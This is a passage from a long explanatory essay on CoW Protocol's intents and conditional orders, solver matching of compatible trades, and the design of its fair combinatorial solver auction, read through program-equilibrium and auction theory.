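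The theory also assumes a numbered list of players fixed in advance, whereas anyone can join a blockchain. Ana doesn't care who supplies her WETH as long as they have some, so Goes wants to identify players by what they own or can do.

Finally, a machine that runs all the commitments together has to receive all of them, and it is unclear who learns what in the process. Goes thinks controlling this would require something like trusted hardware, meaning a computer whose operator can't see what it's processing.

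A commitment can instead take a complete outcome as its input and return true or false. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ana's and Ben's commitments each accept the outcomes in which both deliver or both keep their tokens, and reject the other two. Someone proposes an outcome, and the system only has to check that every commitment accepts it. No commitment runs another, so they can't call each other in an endless loop.

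Tests of this kind are slightly more general than reaction functions. A reaction function gives Ana exactly one action for each action of Ben's, but her test could also accept the outcome in which he delivers and she keeps her token. (His test would still reject it.)

To implement the idea, Goes represents everything as resources, each with a quantity and a rule for when someone may create or consume it. A partial transaction lists the resources a person wants to consume and create, and it is valid if all the rules allow it. Combining two valid partial transactions gives another valid one. The system carries out the combination only if it balances, meaning the amount created equals the amount consumed for every kind of resource.

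In the prisoner's dilemma, Ana creates a resource stating that she cooperates and consumes one stating that Ben does.

| | "Ana cooperates" | "Ben cooperates" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's partial transaction | +1 | −1 |
| Ben's partial transaction | −1 | +1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

Neither half balances alone, so neither takes effect without the other. The same is true of a token swap, in which Ana consumes her DAI and creates WETH that she owns.

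| | DAI | WETH |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's partial transaction | −2,000 | +0.993 |
| Ben's partial transaction | +1,990 | −1 |
| Total | −10 | −0.007 |

This time 10 DAI and 0.007 WETH are left over. Goes calls this remainder "slack", and somebody has to assign it before the total can balance. If Ana and Ben receive it, it is their surplus.

The design also deals with the other two difficulties. Ana's half specifies WETH and doesn't have to name Ben. Because her half is valid or invalid on its own, she can prove that it is valid before anyone completes it, without revealing its contents.

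However, the two examples differ more than the tables suggest. The system delivers the WETH by consuming Ben's and creating Ana's. But a resource stating that Ben cooperates is just a record, and it binds him only if the blockchain can carry out whatever cooperating involves. Goes accepts this limit in the essay *Information flow control, "intentpools", universality, and the end of supply-side blockchain economics*, which describes a herd of cows using a perfect machine for matching intents. A cow that has committed to say "moo" can still stay silent, and the only sanction is that the other cows will see this and may shun it.

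Someone still has to find an acceptable outcome. *Anoma as the universal intent machine for Ethereum*, a later description of the design, explains that Anoma standardises how to verify that an outcome satisfies an intent, but not how to compute that outcome. CoW Protocol divides the work in the same way, with its settlement contract verifying outcomes and its solvers computing them.

### Orders signed by a contract

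An ordinary order has only two adjustable conditions, a price and an expiry date. Traders who want other conditions can keep their tokens in a smart contract and let it sign for them. A contract has no private key, so it "signs" by running code. The settlement contract passes an order to the trader's contract, which returns a fixed value if the order meets its conditions. The code can use anything recorded on the blockchain. CoW Protocol's *Tutorial* describes a contract designed to hold equal values of several tokens. It approves a trade only if both tokens belong to the portfolio and the trade wouldn't overshoot the equal split.

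With the ComposableCoW framework, developers don't have to rewrite all of this for each strategy. It handles what CoW Protocol's *Definitions* calls conditional orders, which let a smart contract place any number of ordinary orders according to programmed logic.

A conditional order names a handler, a contract containing the logic for one type of order, such as a stop-loss. It also includes the trader's settings, called the static input, and an arbitrary number, called the salt, that distinguishes otherwise identical orders. The trader registers the order with ComposableCoW and can remove it later.

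The handler uses the static input and the current state of the blockchain to generate an ordinary order, or indicates that there is none yet. It also validates orders at settlement, usually by generating the order again and checking that the two match. A solver therefore can't substitute an order with a lower minimum.

CoW Protocol's *ComposableCoW* (2023) gives an example in which Alice sells 12 million DAI for at least 7,500 WETH over 30 days. One registration generates 30 orders, each for 400,000 DAI and at least 250 WETH, and she can restrict trading to the first twelve hours of each day. Milkman, a separate contract developed with the investment protocol Yearn Finance, uses a live price feed instead of a fixed limit. This helps an organisation that has to vote before selling 10,000 ETH, because it can approve a rule for setting the limit without knowing what limit will be reasonable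 when the vote ends.

Solvers bid only on ordinary orders that someone has submitted, so registering a conditional order isn't enough to put it up for auction. A watch tower, which is a program outside the blockchain, keeps a list of conditional orders, calls their handlers as new blocks arrive and submits the orders they generate. CoW Protocol runs one by default, but its *Introducing the Programmatic Order Framework* suggests that users who want the most privacy run their own.

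### A stop-loss order, step by step

A stop-loss order sells a token once its price falls to a chosen level, called the strike price. In an example from the developer guide *Stop Loss*, a trader sells 100 GNO tokens for at least 19,000 USDC (a token pegged to the dollar), or $190 each, if the price of GNO falls to $200. The order is valid for 30 days. The prices come from oracles, contracts that publish market prices on the blockchain. If Ana keeps her GNO in a contract wallet, the order proceeds as follows.

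1. Ana's wallet registers the order and allows the vault relayer to withdraw 100 GNO. The registration leaves a public record, and the watch tower adds the order to its list.
2. The watch tower calls the handler at every block, which costs Ana nothing. While GNO is at $230, the handler reports that the price hasn't reached the strike and that the watch tower should try again at the next block.
3. The oracle price falls to $198. The handler returns a fill-or-kill order to sell 100 GNO for at least 19,000 USDC, and the watch tower submits it to the auction.
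4. The winning solver sends a settlement. The settlement contract calls Ana's wallet, which passes the order to ComposableCoW. ComposableCoW confirms that Ana registered it, and the handler checks the oracles again and regenerates the order. If the orders match and the solver pays at least 19,000 USDC, the tokens move.
5. While the price stays low, the handler would keep generating the same order. But it would have the same identifier each time, and the settlement contract fills an order only once.

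If the price recovers and the oracles show $201 when the settlement arrives, the second oracle check fails, so the handler rejects the settlement and Ana keeps her GNO.

Ana's order also rejects any oracle price more than an hour old. If an oracle stops updating during a crash, the handler has the watch tower keep retrying, and the order waits however far the market falls. Suppose the oracle resumes at $180. The strike condition now holds, but a solver would lose money by paying $190, so the order stays unfilled unless the price recovers before it expires. Ana could have set a lower minimum, which makes a sale more likely but allows a worse price. She could also have accepted older oracle prices, but then a fall that the market had already reversed could trigger a sale.

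If the watch tower is offline, the order can fail without leaving any trace. If GNO drops to $195 for an hour, the condition holds and Ana's wallet would approve the sale, but no solver receives the order. If the price recovers before the watch tower is back, she never sells, even though every contract has followed its rules. Ana could have used ComposableCoW to generate the order and submitted it herself, but most people place a stop-loss order so that they don't have to watch the price. Either failure can prevent the sale she wanted but can't make her sell on terms she didn't set.

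Another drawback of public registration is that everyone can see the price at which Ana plans to sell. According to CoW Protocol's reference documentation, traders can instead register a single hash that stands for a whole set of conditional orders. If each order has a random salt, its terms stay hidden until the first ordinary order goes out.

### How much of program equilibrium survives

Conditional orders look more like the programs in Tennenholtz's theory than Ana's simple swap does, because they contain code that acts for its owner. But the code in these examples responds only to time, oracle prices and the owner's balances, not to another trader's order. The framework does allow code that reads other orders, since a handler can read whatever is on the blockchain, including which conditional orders other people have registered.

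Ana's commitment still has three features from the theory. It is conditional, the contract can verify that the condition holds, and the commitment binds her at the one moment when breaking it would hurt Ben. Atomic settlement binds her at that moment without requiring her to commit earlier.

The folk theorems rely on threats that hold a deviating player to the threat point, whereas the only threat in Ana's order is that she keeps her DAI. This is enough in a swap, because keeping her token is the worst she can do to Ben. Walking away would not be enough for the three pirates, two of whom must hire a lawyer together to stop the third.

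CoW Protocol's orders are also narrower than the tests that Goes proposes, which can refer to the whole outcome. Ana's swap order covers only what leaves her wallet and what arrives at the address she names, so she can't make her trade depend on whether Ben gets a fair price or also trades with somebody else.

Goes defends the absence of programs by arguing that "users care about equilibria, not paths". The essay on information flow compares intents to a compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions. Programmers want a correct and efficient result, and would usually get a worse one if they wrote every instruction themselves.

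This argument is convincing for the original swap between Ana and Ben. Two programs that read each other would give each of them 3, and two orders do the same with much less that can go wrong. The argument is weaker when several outcomes pass everyone's test. Ana's order accepts both 0.993 and 1 WETH, but she would rather have 1, so she has a reason to care how the system chooses between them. Goes's essay acknowledges that users may also want properties such as fairness. Its imaginary machine picks at random from the outcomes where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. CoW Protocol has no such machine and relies on solvers to find outcomes and compete over them.

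## Matching orders: how solvers find compatible commitments

A solver starts with a set of signed orders and some outside liquidity, meaning tokens it can get from pools, professional market makers or its own stock. It has to decide what each trader gives and receives so that every trader's terms are met and no token runs short.

CoW Protocol's *What is solving?* describes an order as an acceptance set, the set of all trades the order's author would accept. Suppose Alice offers 10 X for at least 19 Y. If her order is fill-or-kill, she accepts any trade in which she gives exactly 10 X and receives at least 19 Y. If she allows partial fills, she accepts any trade in which she gives up to 10 X and receives at least 1.9 Y for each X. Either way, the set also includes not trading.

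A solution lists a trade for every order and every outside source. It is valid under these conditions:

- Each trade lies in the acceptance set of the trader concerned.
- Traders who exchange the same token for the same other token get the same price.
- The solution follows the protocol's other competition rules.

The tokens also have to balance, since a solver can't pay out tokens that nobody has supplied. Solvers look for a valid solution with a high total of surplus and protocol fees, converted into a common currency at outside prices.

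Every valid solution is a fixed point, because each trader's order permits their trade given what the others supply. Making no trades is always a fixed point too, so the solver has to find a better one. Solvers search off the blockchain, where computation costs little. *Analysis and Evaluation of the CoW Protocol for MEV Mitigation* (Lladrovci, 2023) reports that the winning solver sends the settlement contract a list of prices, the trades, and any calls to outside exchanges. The contract can then check each order against its limit in a single pass, however long the search took, but it doesn't check whether a better solution existed.

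### A ring of three traders

Alice's order arrives together with two others. Bob offers 20 Y for at least 4.8 Z, and Carol offers 5 Z for at least 9.5 X. No two of them can trade on their own, because Alice wants Bob's token, Bob wants Carol's and Carol wants Alice's. But a solver can satisfy all three by valuing X at 2, Y at 1 and Z at 4.

| Trader | Gives | Requires at least | Receives | Surplus |
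|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 X | 19 Y | 20 Y | 1 Y |
| Bob | 20 Y | 4.8 Z | 5 Z | 0.2 Z |
| Carol | 5 Z | 9.5 X | 10 X | 0.5 X |

At these prices each trader gives tokens worth 20 and receives tokens worth 20. A ring extends the coincidence of wants to traders who don't want each other's tokens. Gnosis, the company that developed the protocol, planned for rings early on. A specification on its forum, *MVP on-chain multi-token batch auctions*, described five-minute batches in which rings settle atomically.

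A ring can work only if the lowest rates its traders accept multiply to at most 1. Alice requires 1.9 Y per X, Bob 0.24 Z per Y and Carol 1.9 X per Z, so the product is about 0.87. At these rates, someone who took 1 X from Alice would need to give Carol only 0.87 X to complete the ring, leaving a surplus of 0.13 X. If Bob had required 5.6 Z for his 20 Y, or 0.28 Z per Y, the product would be about 1.01 and no prices could satisfy all three.

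Alice's order doesn't mention Carol, who receives her X, or the Z that Carol gives to Bob. Each trader needs to state only their own terms, and the solver connects them. Because settlement is atomic, Alice keeps her X if any other trade in the ring fails.

### When the amounts don't fit

Dave wants to sell 10 X for at least 19 Y, and Erin offers 12 Y for at least 6 X. Any price from 1.9 to 2 Y per X suits them both. But if Dave's order is fill-or-kill, the two can't trade with each other, because he needs at least 19 Y and Erin offers only 12.

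Changing the price doesn't help, because at any price someone who is willing to trade can't. Between 1.9 and 2, Dave and Erin both want to trade, but neither can. Below 1.9 only Erin wants to, and above 2 only Dave does. European electricity auctions have the same problem with all-or-nothing bids, and they reject some bids even though the bidder would have accepted the price.

If Dave accepts a partial fill, he can sell between 6 and 6.32 X for Erin's 12 Y. The usual rule for batch auctions determines the exact amount: an order executes in full if the price is better than its limit, not at all if the price is worse, and in part only if the two are equal. *Augmenting Batch Exchanges with Constant Function Market Makers* (Ramseyer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) states this rule as an axiom. Dave sells only part of his X, so the price must be his limit of 1.9. Erin gets 6.32 X, and the entire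 gain goes to her because hers is the smaller order.

The same rule would set the price that Ana's and Ben's orders left open when Ben allowed partial fills. The only price that clears the market is 2,000 DAI per WETH. If Ben gave less than 1 WETH for Ana's 2,000 DAI, the price would be above his limit and he would still have WETH to sell, which the rule forbids.

Outside liquidity can also complete Dave's fill-or-kill order. If Erin takes 6 X for her 12 Y, the solver has 4 X left and must sell them to a pool for at least 7 Y. Lladrovci calls this a partial coincidence of wants.

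### One price for everyone

In the earlier sandwich example, the attacker and the victim each paid 100 B, but the attacker went first and received 90.9 A, while the victim received 75.8 A. If both payments go into one batch, the pool gives 166.7 A for the 200 B, and each buyer gets 83.3 A regardless of who came first.

*SPEEDEX* (Ramseyer, Goel and Mazières, 2021) applies this idea to a whole exchange. It gives every token a single value for each block, as in the ring above, and every trade between two tokens uses the ratio of their values. An attacker who buys a token and resells it within the block gets the same price both times and makes no profit. Trading through a third token doesn't help either, because the ratios multiply to the direct price. An attacker might still profit by delaying somebody's order until a later block.

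These prices also leave little room for bargaining. Clearing prices always exist for orders that sell a given amount and allow partial fills. They are also unique up to scale, apart from technical exceptions such as an empty market. In the ring, the prices must be in the ratio 2:1:4. The folk theorems, by contrast, allow many divisions of the gains and don't select one.

The uniqueness disappears once pools take part. In an example from Ramseyer and colleagues, a pool holds 1 A and 4 B, and a trader wants to sell 1 A for at least 1 B. The pool's formula allows it to pay up to 2 B, so every price from 1 to 2 is an equilibrium. The trader prefers 2, while the pool's depositors prefer 1. No batch exchange can always choose the best equilibrium for traders and also guarantee that pools with consistent prices before the batch still have consistent prices afterwards. When prices are inconsistent,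 other people can trade between the pools at the depositors' expense.

CoW Protocol once used a single set of prices for each batch but no longer requires this, according to *Walraswap* (2023), a proposal for a rival exchange. It now requires uniform directed prices, which means that everyone who sells X for Y in the same solution gets the same rate (with an allowance for orders that cost more to execute), but someone who sells Y for X may get a different one. CoW Protocol's *Fair Combinatorial Batch Auction* states that this makes the order of trades irrelevant. That is true for two people trading in the same direction, who can't gain by going first. But the guarantee is weaker than SPEEDEX's, because rates in opposite directions, or around a ring, don't have to be consistent. The position of the whole batch within a block also still matters.

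*Walraswap* points out another difference. Because CoW Protocol maximises surplus, a solution may leave out an order that would have traded at the clearing prices. The trader who placed that order can then see others trade at a rate they would have accepted too.

### Which orders make matching hard

A market is easiest to clear when it contains only sell orders that allow partial fills. SPEEDEX starts with arbitrary prices, adds up how much of each token people would buy and sell at those prices, raises the price of any token in short supply and lowers the others, then repeats. If a sell order can trade at the current prices, so can every order with a lower limit price that sells the same token for the same other token. SPEEDEX can therefore sort the orders once and look up the totals in each round instead of checking every order. With 50 tokens and tens of millions of open orders, the prototype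 processed more than 200,000 transactions per second.

The prices are approximate, so the system charges a commission of about 0.003% to cover shortfalls and may leave some orders close to the market price unfilled. Prices are easier to find when there are more orders, because each one has less influence on the total. Adding tokens makes the computation harder, and one step slows dramatically beyond 60 to 80 tokens.

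Buy orders, which are orders to buy a fixed amount for as little as possible, make the problem PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems, typically ones like finding fixed points, that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. Buy orders make the problem hard because a buyer who gets a better rate gives up less. If X is scarce and its price rises, someone selling X to buy exactly 100 Y needs to sell less X, which can make the shortage worse. Gudmundsson and Hougaard's method for computing fixed points has a similar limitation, since it relies on nobody investing less when others invest more. Ramseyer and colleagues suggest computing prices from the sell orders alone and fitting in the buy orders afterwards.

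Fill-or-kill orders cause a different problem because a solver can't split them. Suppose someone wants exactly 100 tokens and others are selling indivisible lots of 17, 29, 38, 45 and 52. Three of the lots (17, 38 and 45) add up to 100, but each additional lot doubles the number of possible combinations. Sandholm and Suri proved in *Market Clearability* (2001) that clearing a market is NP-complete when bidders state fixed prices and quantities, even with a single good. If the auctioneer may throw away leftovers, a fast method can get as close to the optimum as desired, but no such method exists if everything must balance exactly. This suggests that pools make a solver's task easier, since they will usually take what is left over.

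Sandholm and Suri also found that when bidders submit supply and demand curves, an auctioneer can clear the market quickly by charging everyone the same price, but the problem becomes NP-complete if the auctioneer can charge different bidders different prices.

Richer conditions are generally even harder to match. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) describes a market in which people bet on logical combinations of events, such as "A happens and B does not". Matching these bets is co-NP-complete if the auctioneer can divide them. If not, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder. Special structure sometimes avoids this difficulty. For example, *Pricing and clearing combinatorial markets with singleton and swap orders* (2014) gives efficient algorithms for the opening auction of a futures exchange. CoW Protocol restricts orders to swaps between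 two tokens, which limits what traders can express but makes the search more manageable.

CoW Protocol allows both fill-or-kill and buy orders, so no known method is certain to find the best solution quickly. *An Optimization Model for Multi-Asset Batch Auctions with Uniform Clearing Prices* (Walther, 2019) formulated the original version of the problem as a mixed-integer program, which combines yes-or-no choices with continuous amounts. General software can solve such programs, but with no guarantee of how long it will take, and *SPEEDEX* gives a limit of 100 orders per batch. Solvers now have about two seconds, according to *Hybrid Genetic Algorithm for Optimal User Order Routing* (2025). It proposes breeding candidate solutions, each specifying a set of routes through the pools and the share of the trade to send along each.

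### How often traders are matched with each other

In practice the search is usually much simpler, because most batches contain only one order. Lladrovci examined 103,361 CoW Protocol batches on Ethereum from March to July 2023 and found that 84.9% contained a single trade, with an average of 1.31 trades per batch.

To measure matching, Lladrovci calculated how much of each token traders received came from other traders in the same batch. In about 2% of batches, matching supplied at least a tenth of the value. Across all batches, it supplied roughly 1% of the dollar total. The calculation applies one day's token prices to the whole period, which is crude but can't account for a share that small. In 2,697 cases, solvers matched less than they could have. Sometimes this was deliberate. For instance, when one trader was buying WETH with an obscure token and another was selling WETH for a different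 obscure token, the solver had to find a market for both obscure tokens anyway.

Low traffic is one likely cause. Lladrovci also treated each block of trades on Uniswap, which is much busier, as a batch. Over a few days in May 2023, matching could typically have supplied 20% to 40% of the volume. This is an upper bound because it ignores the traders' limits and includes every swap, so the two halves of a sandwich attack would count as a coincidence of wants.

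*RediSwap* (2024) instead looked at where the tokens came from, using about 664,000 CoW Protocol orders and 727,000 UniswapX orders from September 2023 to August 2024. If a transaction contained one order and involved no pool, the study inferred that the solver had supplied its own tokens.

| | CoW Protocol | UniswapX |
|---|---|---|
| Orders filled from a solver's own tokens | 12.5% to 17.7% | Over 84% |
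| Transactions containing a single order | Most | Over 99% |
| Transactions containing two orders | 17.6% | Under 1% |

Most of the remaining orders on CoW Protocol presumably went through pools, at least in part. The balance between the two sources depends on which solvers win. *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes* (2025) found that the market maker Wintermute was the largest solver on CoW Protocol, with a quarter of the volume. Blockworks later reported that market makers' quotes were losing ground to pools as Ethereum upgrades and newer designs made pools cheaper to use.

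These measurements are a few years old, and the protocol has since grown from about 1,000 trades a day in Lladrovci's sample to nearly 9,800 in April 2026, based on CoW DAO's monthly total. Matches should be more common now, but that is still only one trade every nine seconds, spread over several blockchains and many tokens. The Block's *CoW Swap surges to 26% market share* (2025) credited the protocol's growth partly to its "direct-match model". The measured shares make that hard to believe, unless matching increased enormously in the months after *RediSwap*'s data end.

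### Who is on the other side

When a solver fills Ana's order from its own stock, the trade resembles a purchase from a dealer, apart from the atomic settlement. Ana commits in advance and the solver decides after reading her terms, so their conditions aren't circular. "Cooperation between traders" is therefore a poor description of a typical order.

When the counterparty is a pool, the people who deposited tokens in it have agreed in advance to any trade its formula allows, so the pool is a conditional commitment, much like a reaction function. When Ana trades with it, a contract joins her commitment to those of strangers who may have made theirs months earlier. This is a kind of cooperation, but the depositors' offer is open to everyone and doesn't depend on what Ana has signed.

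The ring and the direct match are closer to the theory, because each order can be filled on its terms only if the others are filled too. They also create a gain that no single order could. Suppose one person sells 100 B for A and another sells 100 A for B, and the pool again holds 1,000 of each. Either would get 90.9 tokens from the pool alone, but a solver with both orders can give each of them 100. *Combinatorial Auctions without a Numeraire* (2024) includes this gain in its auction model, where a solver can produce more of what one trader wants if it also has the other's trade. The extra 9.1 A and 9.1 B are available only because both people signed, and the limit prices in their orders don't determine who should receive this gain.

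## CoW Protocol's auction: choosing an outcome and dividing the gain

CoW Protocol uses an auction to determine who receives the gain from matching orders, since neither the traders' limit prices nor the folk theorems do so. The auction resembles a mediator that traders authorise by signing an order, except that it selects from outcomes that competing solvers propose.

### From an order to a reward

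CoW Protocol's server collects signed orders off the blockchain and sends them to the solvers as a batch. Each solver has a limited time to return one or more solutions, and the protocol gives every solution a score. For an order to sell a fixed amount, CoW Protocol defines the score as

score = (surplus + protocol fee) × outside price of the token bought.

A solution's score is the sum of its orders' scores. Suppose a solver can get 0.999 WETH for Ana's 2,000 DAI, and the protocol takes a fee of 0.0002 WETH. Ana receives 0.9988 WETH, which is 0.0058 WETH more than her minimum of 0.993. At 2,000 DAI per WETH, her order's score is (0.0058 + 0.0002) × 2,000, or 12 DAI.

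Because the score measures the distance from Ana's limit, a loose limit adds more to it than a tight one. This can matter when the protocol chooses between solutions that cover different orders, but not when solvers compete over her order alone, since their solutions are all scored against the same limit.

The winning solver on Ethereum has three blocks, or about 36 seconds, to settle the trade. Under the rule in CoW Protocol's *Solver rewards*, it then earns

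reward = total score − reference score − missing score, subject to a cap.

The total score is the sum of the scores of all winning solutions in the auction. The reference score is the total the auction would have reached without this solver's bids, and the missing score is the score of any winning solutions the solver failed to settle in time. If Ana's order is the only one, and the two best bids score 12 and 11.90, the winner earns 0.10 DAI. The protocol pays this in its own COW token, so it doesn't reduce the 0.9988 WETH that Ana receives.

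### When honest bidding pays

The rule follows the logic of a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the winner can really produce a score of 12 but bids some lower number s. If it still wins, it keeps the difference of 12 − s and earns a reward of s − 11.90. The sum is 0.10 whatever s is, so a lower bid gains nothing and risks losing the auction. A bid above 12 risks winning at a loss. (In practice, "honest" means after costs and risks. *How penalties affect bidding of solvers*, a post on the protocol's forum, calculates that a solver with $10 of surplus and a 90% chance of settling should bid $9.)

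The cap weakens this argument. On Ethereum, the reward can't exceed half the protocol's fee on the trades that the solver settles. Ana's fee is worth 0.40 DAI, so the cap is 0.20 DAI. If the runner-up bids 11, an honest winner earns a reward of 0.20, but a winner that bids 11.20 keeps 0.80 and still earns the same reward. A solver's best bid therefore depends on its rival's bid, as in a first-price auction, where winners pay what they bid.

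*Combinatorial Auctions*, a 2025 forum post about solver rewards, reported that the cap mattered in only about 9% of auctions. The cap was then a fixed amount, 0.012 ETH in CoW Protocol's simulations, or $24 at Ana's exchange rate. A proposal summarised by Alea Research (2025) tied the cap to fees instead and introduced a fee of 0.02% on volume. On a trade of $14,000, roughly the average in April 2026, that fee alone would put the cap at $1.40. The cap therefore probably binds much more often now, which gives solvers more reason to bid strategically.

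Competition also determines how much Ana's limit matters. With several good bids, she gets a price close to the best any solver can find, so a loose limit costs her little. If only one solver bids, the reference score is zero and the reward soon reaches its cap. That solver can offer Ana exactly her minimum and keep the rest of the gain.

*CIP-Draft*, a proposal to align rewards with revenue, warned that solvers might hold a private auction and submit only the winning bid. The same solver would win, but without a second bid it could collect the maximum reward every time.

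CoW Protocol now pays for losing bids too. Any part of the fee allowance that isn't spent on performance rewards goes into a weekly fund. In *CIP-85*'s example, the protocol earns 0.03 ETH, so the 50% allowance is 0.015 ETH. The uncapped reward is 0.01 ETH, which goes to the winner, and the remaining 0.005 ETH goes into the fund. Since June 2026, each solver's share of the fund has depended on how much surplus it offered on executed market orders, including those it lost, and how reliably it settled the orders it won. This gives solvers a reason to submit the second-best bids on which the reference score depends.

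### One winner per batch

An earlier version of CoW Protocol's *Solver competition rules* awarded the whole batch to the solver with the highest score. If one solver had the best solution for Ana's order and another had the best for an unrelated order, one of the orders had to wait for a later auction, even though the two trades were compatible.

The old rule could also divide the gains unfairly. In this example, two solvers bid on two orders, with the amounts converted into a common currency.

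| | Order 1 alone | Order 2 alone | Both orders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 98 | 100 | 100.5 and 104 (total 204.5) |
| Solver B | 101 | 97 | 102 and 101 (total 203) |

A has the highest total and would win the batch. But the trader who placed order 1 would get 100.5, although B offered 101 for that order alone. The other trader would get some of the gain from combining the orders, plus the half unit that order 1 could have had without combining.

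The auctioneer can't just move half a unit from order 2 to order 1, because the traders want different tokens. Canidio and Henneke give the example of one trader who wants DOGE and another who wants ETH. A solver may find more DOGE, but the auctioneer doesn't know how much it would cost to convert the excess into ETH. CoW Protocol dealt with such cases by checking prices against public pools after settlement, which took a lot of work and gave its core team considerable discretion.

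### The fair combinatorial auction

*CIP-67* (Angelidakis, Canidio and colleagues, 2025) proposed an auction that can have several winners and checks fairness before choosing them. CoW DAO approved it in May 2025 with 48.75 million votes in favour and about 4,000 against, and the protocol began phasing it in that summer. Solvers can bid on both single orders and combinations of them. The auction proceeds as follows.

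1. The protocol finds the best single bid for each order. In the example, these are B's 101 for order 1 and A's 100 for order 2. Together they form the benchmark.
2. It excludes any joint bid that gives an order less than its benchmark. A's joint bid fails because 100.5 is less than 101. B's passes, since 102 and 101 are both high enough.
3. It looks for the combination of remaining bids with the highest total. B's joint bid is worth 203 and the two best single bids 201, so B wins both orders.

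The traders receive 1.5 less in total than under the old rule, but neither gets less than the best single bid. B's reward before the cap is 203 − 198 = 5, where 198 is the sum of A's single bids. A's joint bid doesn't count towards the reference score because the protocol has already excluded it. Under the old rule, A would have won and earned 204.5 − 203 = 1.5, so the fairness test can make winning more profitable by removing a strong rival.

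Solver A might have been able to offer 101.5 and 103 instead, which would have passed the test and won. But solvers have to submit joint bids without knowing the benchmark. Canidio and Henneke show that collecting and publishing the single bids first doesn't solve this problem in their model. Solvers don't want to give away information that a rival could use in the second round, so their single bids become uninformative and the result is an ordinary batch auction.

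The actual protocol groups all orders that sell the same token for the same other token, and one winning bid must cover the whole group. Traders going in the same direction therefore still get a uniform price. Finding the best combination of bids is NP-hard, so Angelidakis and colleagues proposed a shortcut that repeatedly takes the highest-scoring remaining bid and discards every bid that overlaps with it.

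### A model with two traders and two solvers

Canidio and Henneke, who both work for CoW Protocol, model these auctions with two orders and two solvers, each specialising in a different order. A solver working outside its speciality can produce a known amount, say 100 units. The specialist can produce more, but only it knows exactly how much. A solver that executes both orders multiplies its output on each by a factor g, which represents the gains from batching. In the examples below, g is 1.05 and all units have the same value.

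If the two orders are sold in separate first-price auctions, each trader gets at most 100, because the specialist only has to match the other solver, which can't safely offer more than it could produce if it won that order alone. An auction for the whole batch makes the specialists compete with each other, and the traders get more than 210 in total. But a solver offering 213 in total pays the same whether it splits that into 105 and 108 or 95 and 118, so in some equilibria one trader gets less than the 100 available in a separate auction.

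In the fair combinatorial auction with first-price bids on single orders, there is only one equilibrium, which can take three forms.

| What the specialists can produce on one order alone | Regime | Winner | What the traders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 and 114 | Specialisation | Each specialist wins its own order | 105 each |
| 103 and 102 | Competitive batching | The better joint bid wins both orders | At least 105 each |
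| 112 and 102 | Uncompetitive batching | The first specialist wins both orders | 105 each |

A solver that executes both orders can produce 105 on the order outside its speciality. A joint bid is most likely to fail the fairness test on that order, so both solvers offer as much there as they can. A specialist that can produce at least 105 by executing only the order it specialises in therefore bids exactly 105 for it. This excludes the rival's joint bid, because a joint bid must beat a rival's single bid, not just match it.

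In the first row, both specialists can do this, so both joint bids fail and each specialist wins its own order. In the second row, neither can, so the joint bids compete on their totals. In the third row, only the first specialist can, so it excludes its rival and wins both orders with the lowest offer that passes the test.

Each trader gets at least 105 in every case, which is more than separate auctions would give them, but their combined total is lower than in a batch auction. In the first row, the solvers produce 226 and pass on only 210, whereas a batch auction would always have returned more than 210. The loss is smaller when batching adds more (when g is large), because competitive batching then becomes the usual outcome.

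The protection also depends on using first-price auctions for the single orders, because the highest bid then sets the benchmark and either solver can raise it. With second-price auctions, the benchmark for each order is the lower of the two single bids. If both solvers bid zero, neither can raise the benchmark alone, because the other's bid is still zero. The test then excludes nothing, so all the batch auction's equilibria remain, including the unfair ones.

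Canidio and Henneke also show that the batch auction can be unfair in every equilibrium. In their example, solvers can execute both orders in two ways, one of which produces much more of the first token but less of the second. If the first token is valuable enough, the second trader always receives less than in a separate auction. The fair auction with first-price single bids still protects that trader.

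These results may not fully apply to CoW Protocol. The finding that batch auctions return more than separate ones depends on each order having only one specialist. Canidio and Henneke acknowledge that with two equally good specialists per order, separate auctions are competitive too and may return more. This matters because CoW Protocol's main competitors use separate auctions, usually with many solvers. The model's solvers also earn only what they keep from the trades, while CoW Protocol's solvers receive an additional payment meant to make honest bidding worthwhile. The three regimes therefore show how a fairness test can affect incentives, but they do not predict how CoW Protocol's solvers behave.

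### A fallback built from bids

Individual rationality in the folk theorems guarantees each player at least their threat point. Ana's threat point is keeping her DAI, and her limit price ensures that she does no worse than that by her own estimate. The fairness test adds a second, usually higher floor. This floor is more like an outside option in cooperative game theory, which is what a player could get without joining the group.

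Both theories usually assume that the players know these numbers. CoW Protocol doesn't know what Ana's order would fetch alone, so it has to infer this from the bids of solvers, who have a stake in the answer. (If tokens could be exchanged freely at known prices, the auctioneer could use those prices as limits and wouldn't need a fairness test.)

*Combinatorial Auctions* shows how a solver can profit by lowering the floor. Three solvers bid on three orders.

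| | Order a | Order b | Order c | Joint bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver 1 | 9 | 19 | None | 10 for a, 25 for b |
| Solver 2 | None | 3 | 1 | 19 for b, 11 for c |
| Solver 3 | 11 | None | 11 | 11 for a, 11 for c |

If everyone bids honestly, solver 3's bid of 11 for order a excludes solver 1's joint bid. The best remaining combination is worth 41. Without solver 3, the best combination would be worth 39 (the reference score), so solver 3 earns 2. If solver 3 instead bids 10 for order a, solver 1's joint bid is no longer excluded, and together with solver 3's bid for order c it brings the total to 46. The reference score is still 39, so solver 3 now earns 7.

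The total rises by 5, but the trader behind order a gets 10 instead of 11. Solver 3 concealed that it could have given this trader more, so the outcome still satisfies the auction's fairness rule.

*Combinatorial Auctions* states that misreporting is never profitable when a batch has at most two orders, as about 85% of batches did at the time. But solvers can also manipulate the floor by raising it, which takes only two orders. In the earlier example with solvers A and B, suppose B can deliver only 100 for order 1 alone. If B bids honestly, A's joint bid passes and wins, and B gets nothing. If B bids 101, it excludes A's joint bid and wins with its own joint bid, so it never has to deliver the 101 it bid for order 1. The second trader then gets 101 instead of 104. CoW DAO's rules forbid systematic overbidding, but an inflated bid that the solver never has to execute is hard to detect.

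Even an accurate floor protects only individual orders. A bid for three orders can pass even if two of the traders would have done better in a bid for just their two orders. This guarantee is weaker than the strong mediated equilibrium of Monderer and Tennenholtz, which rules out profitable deviations by groups.

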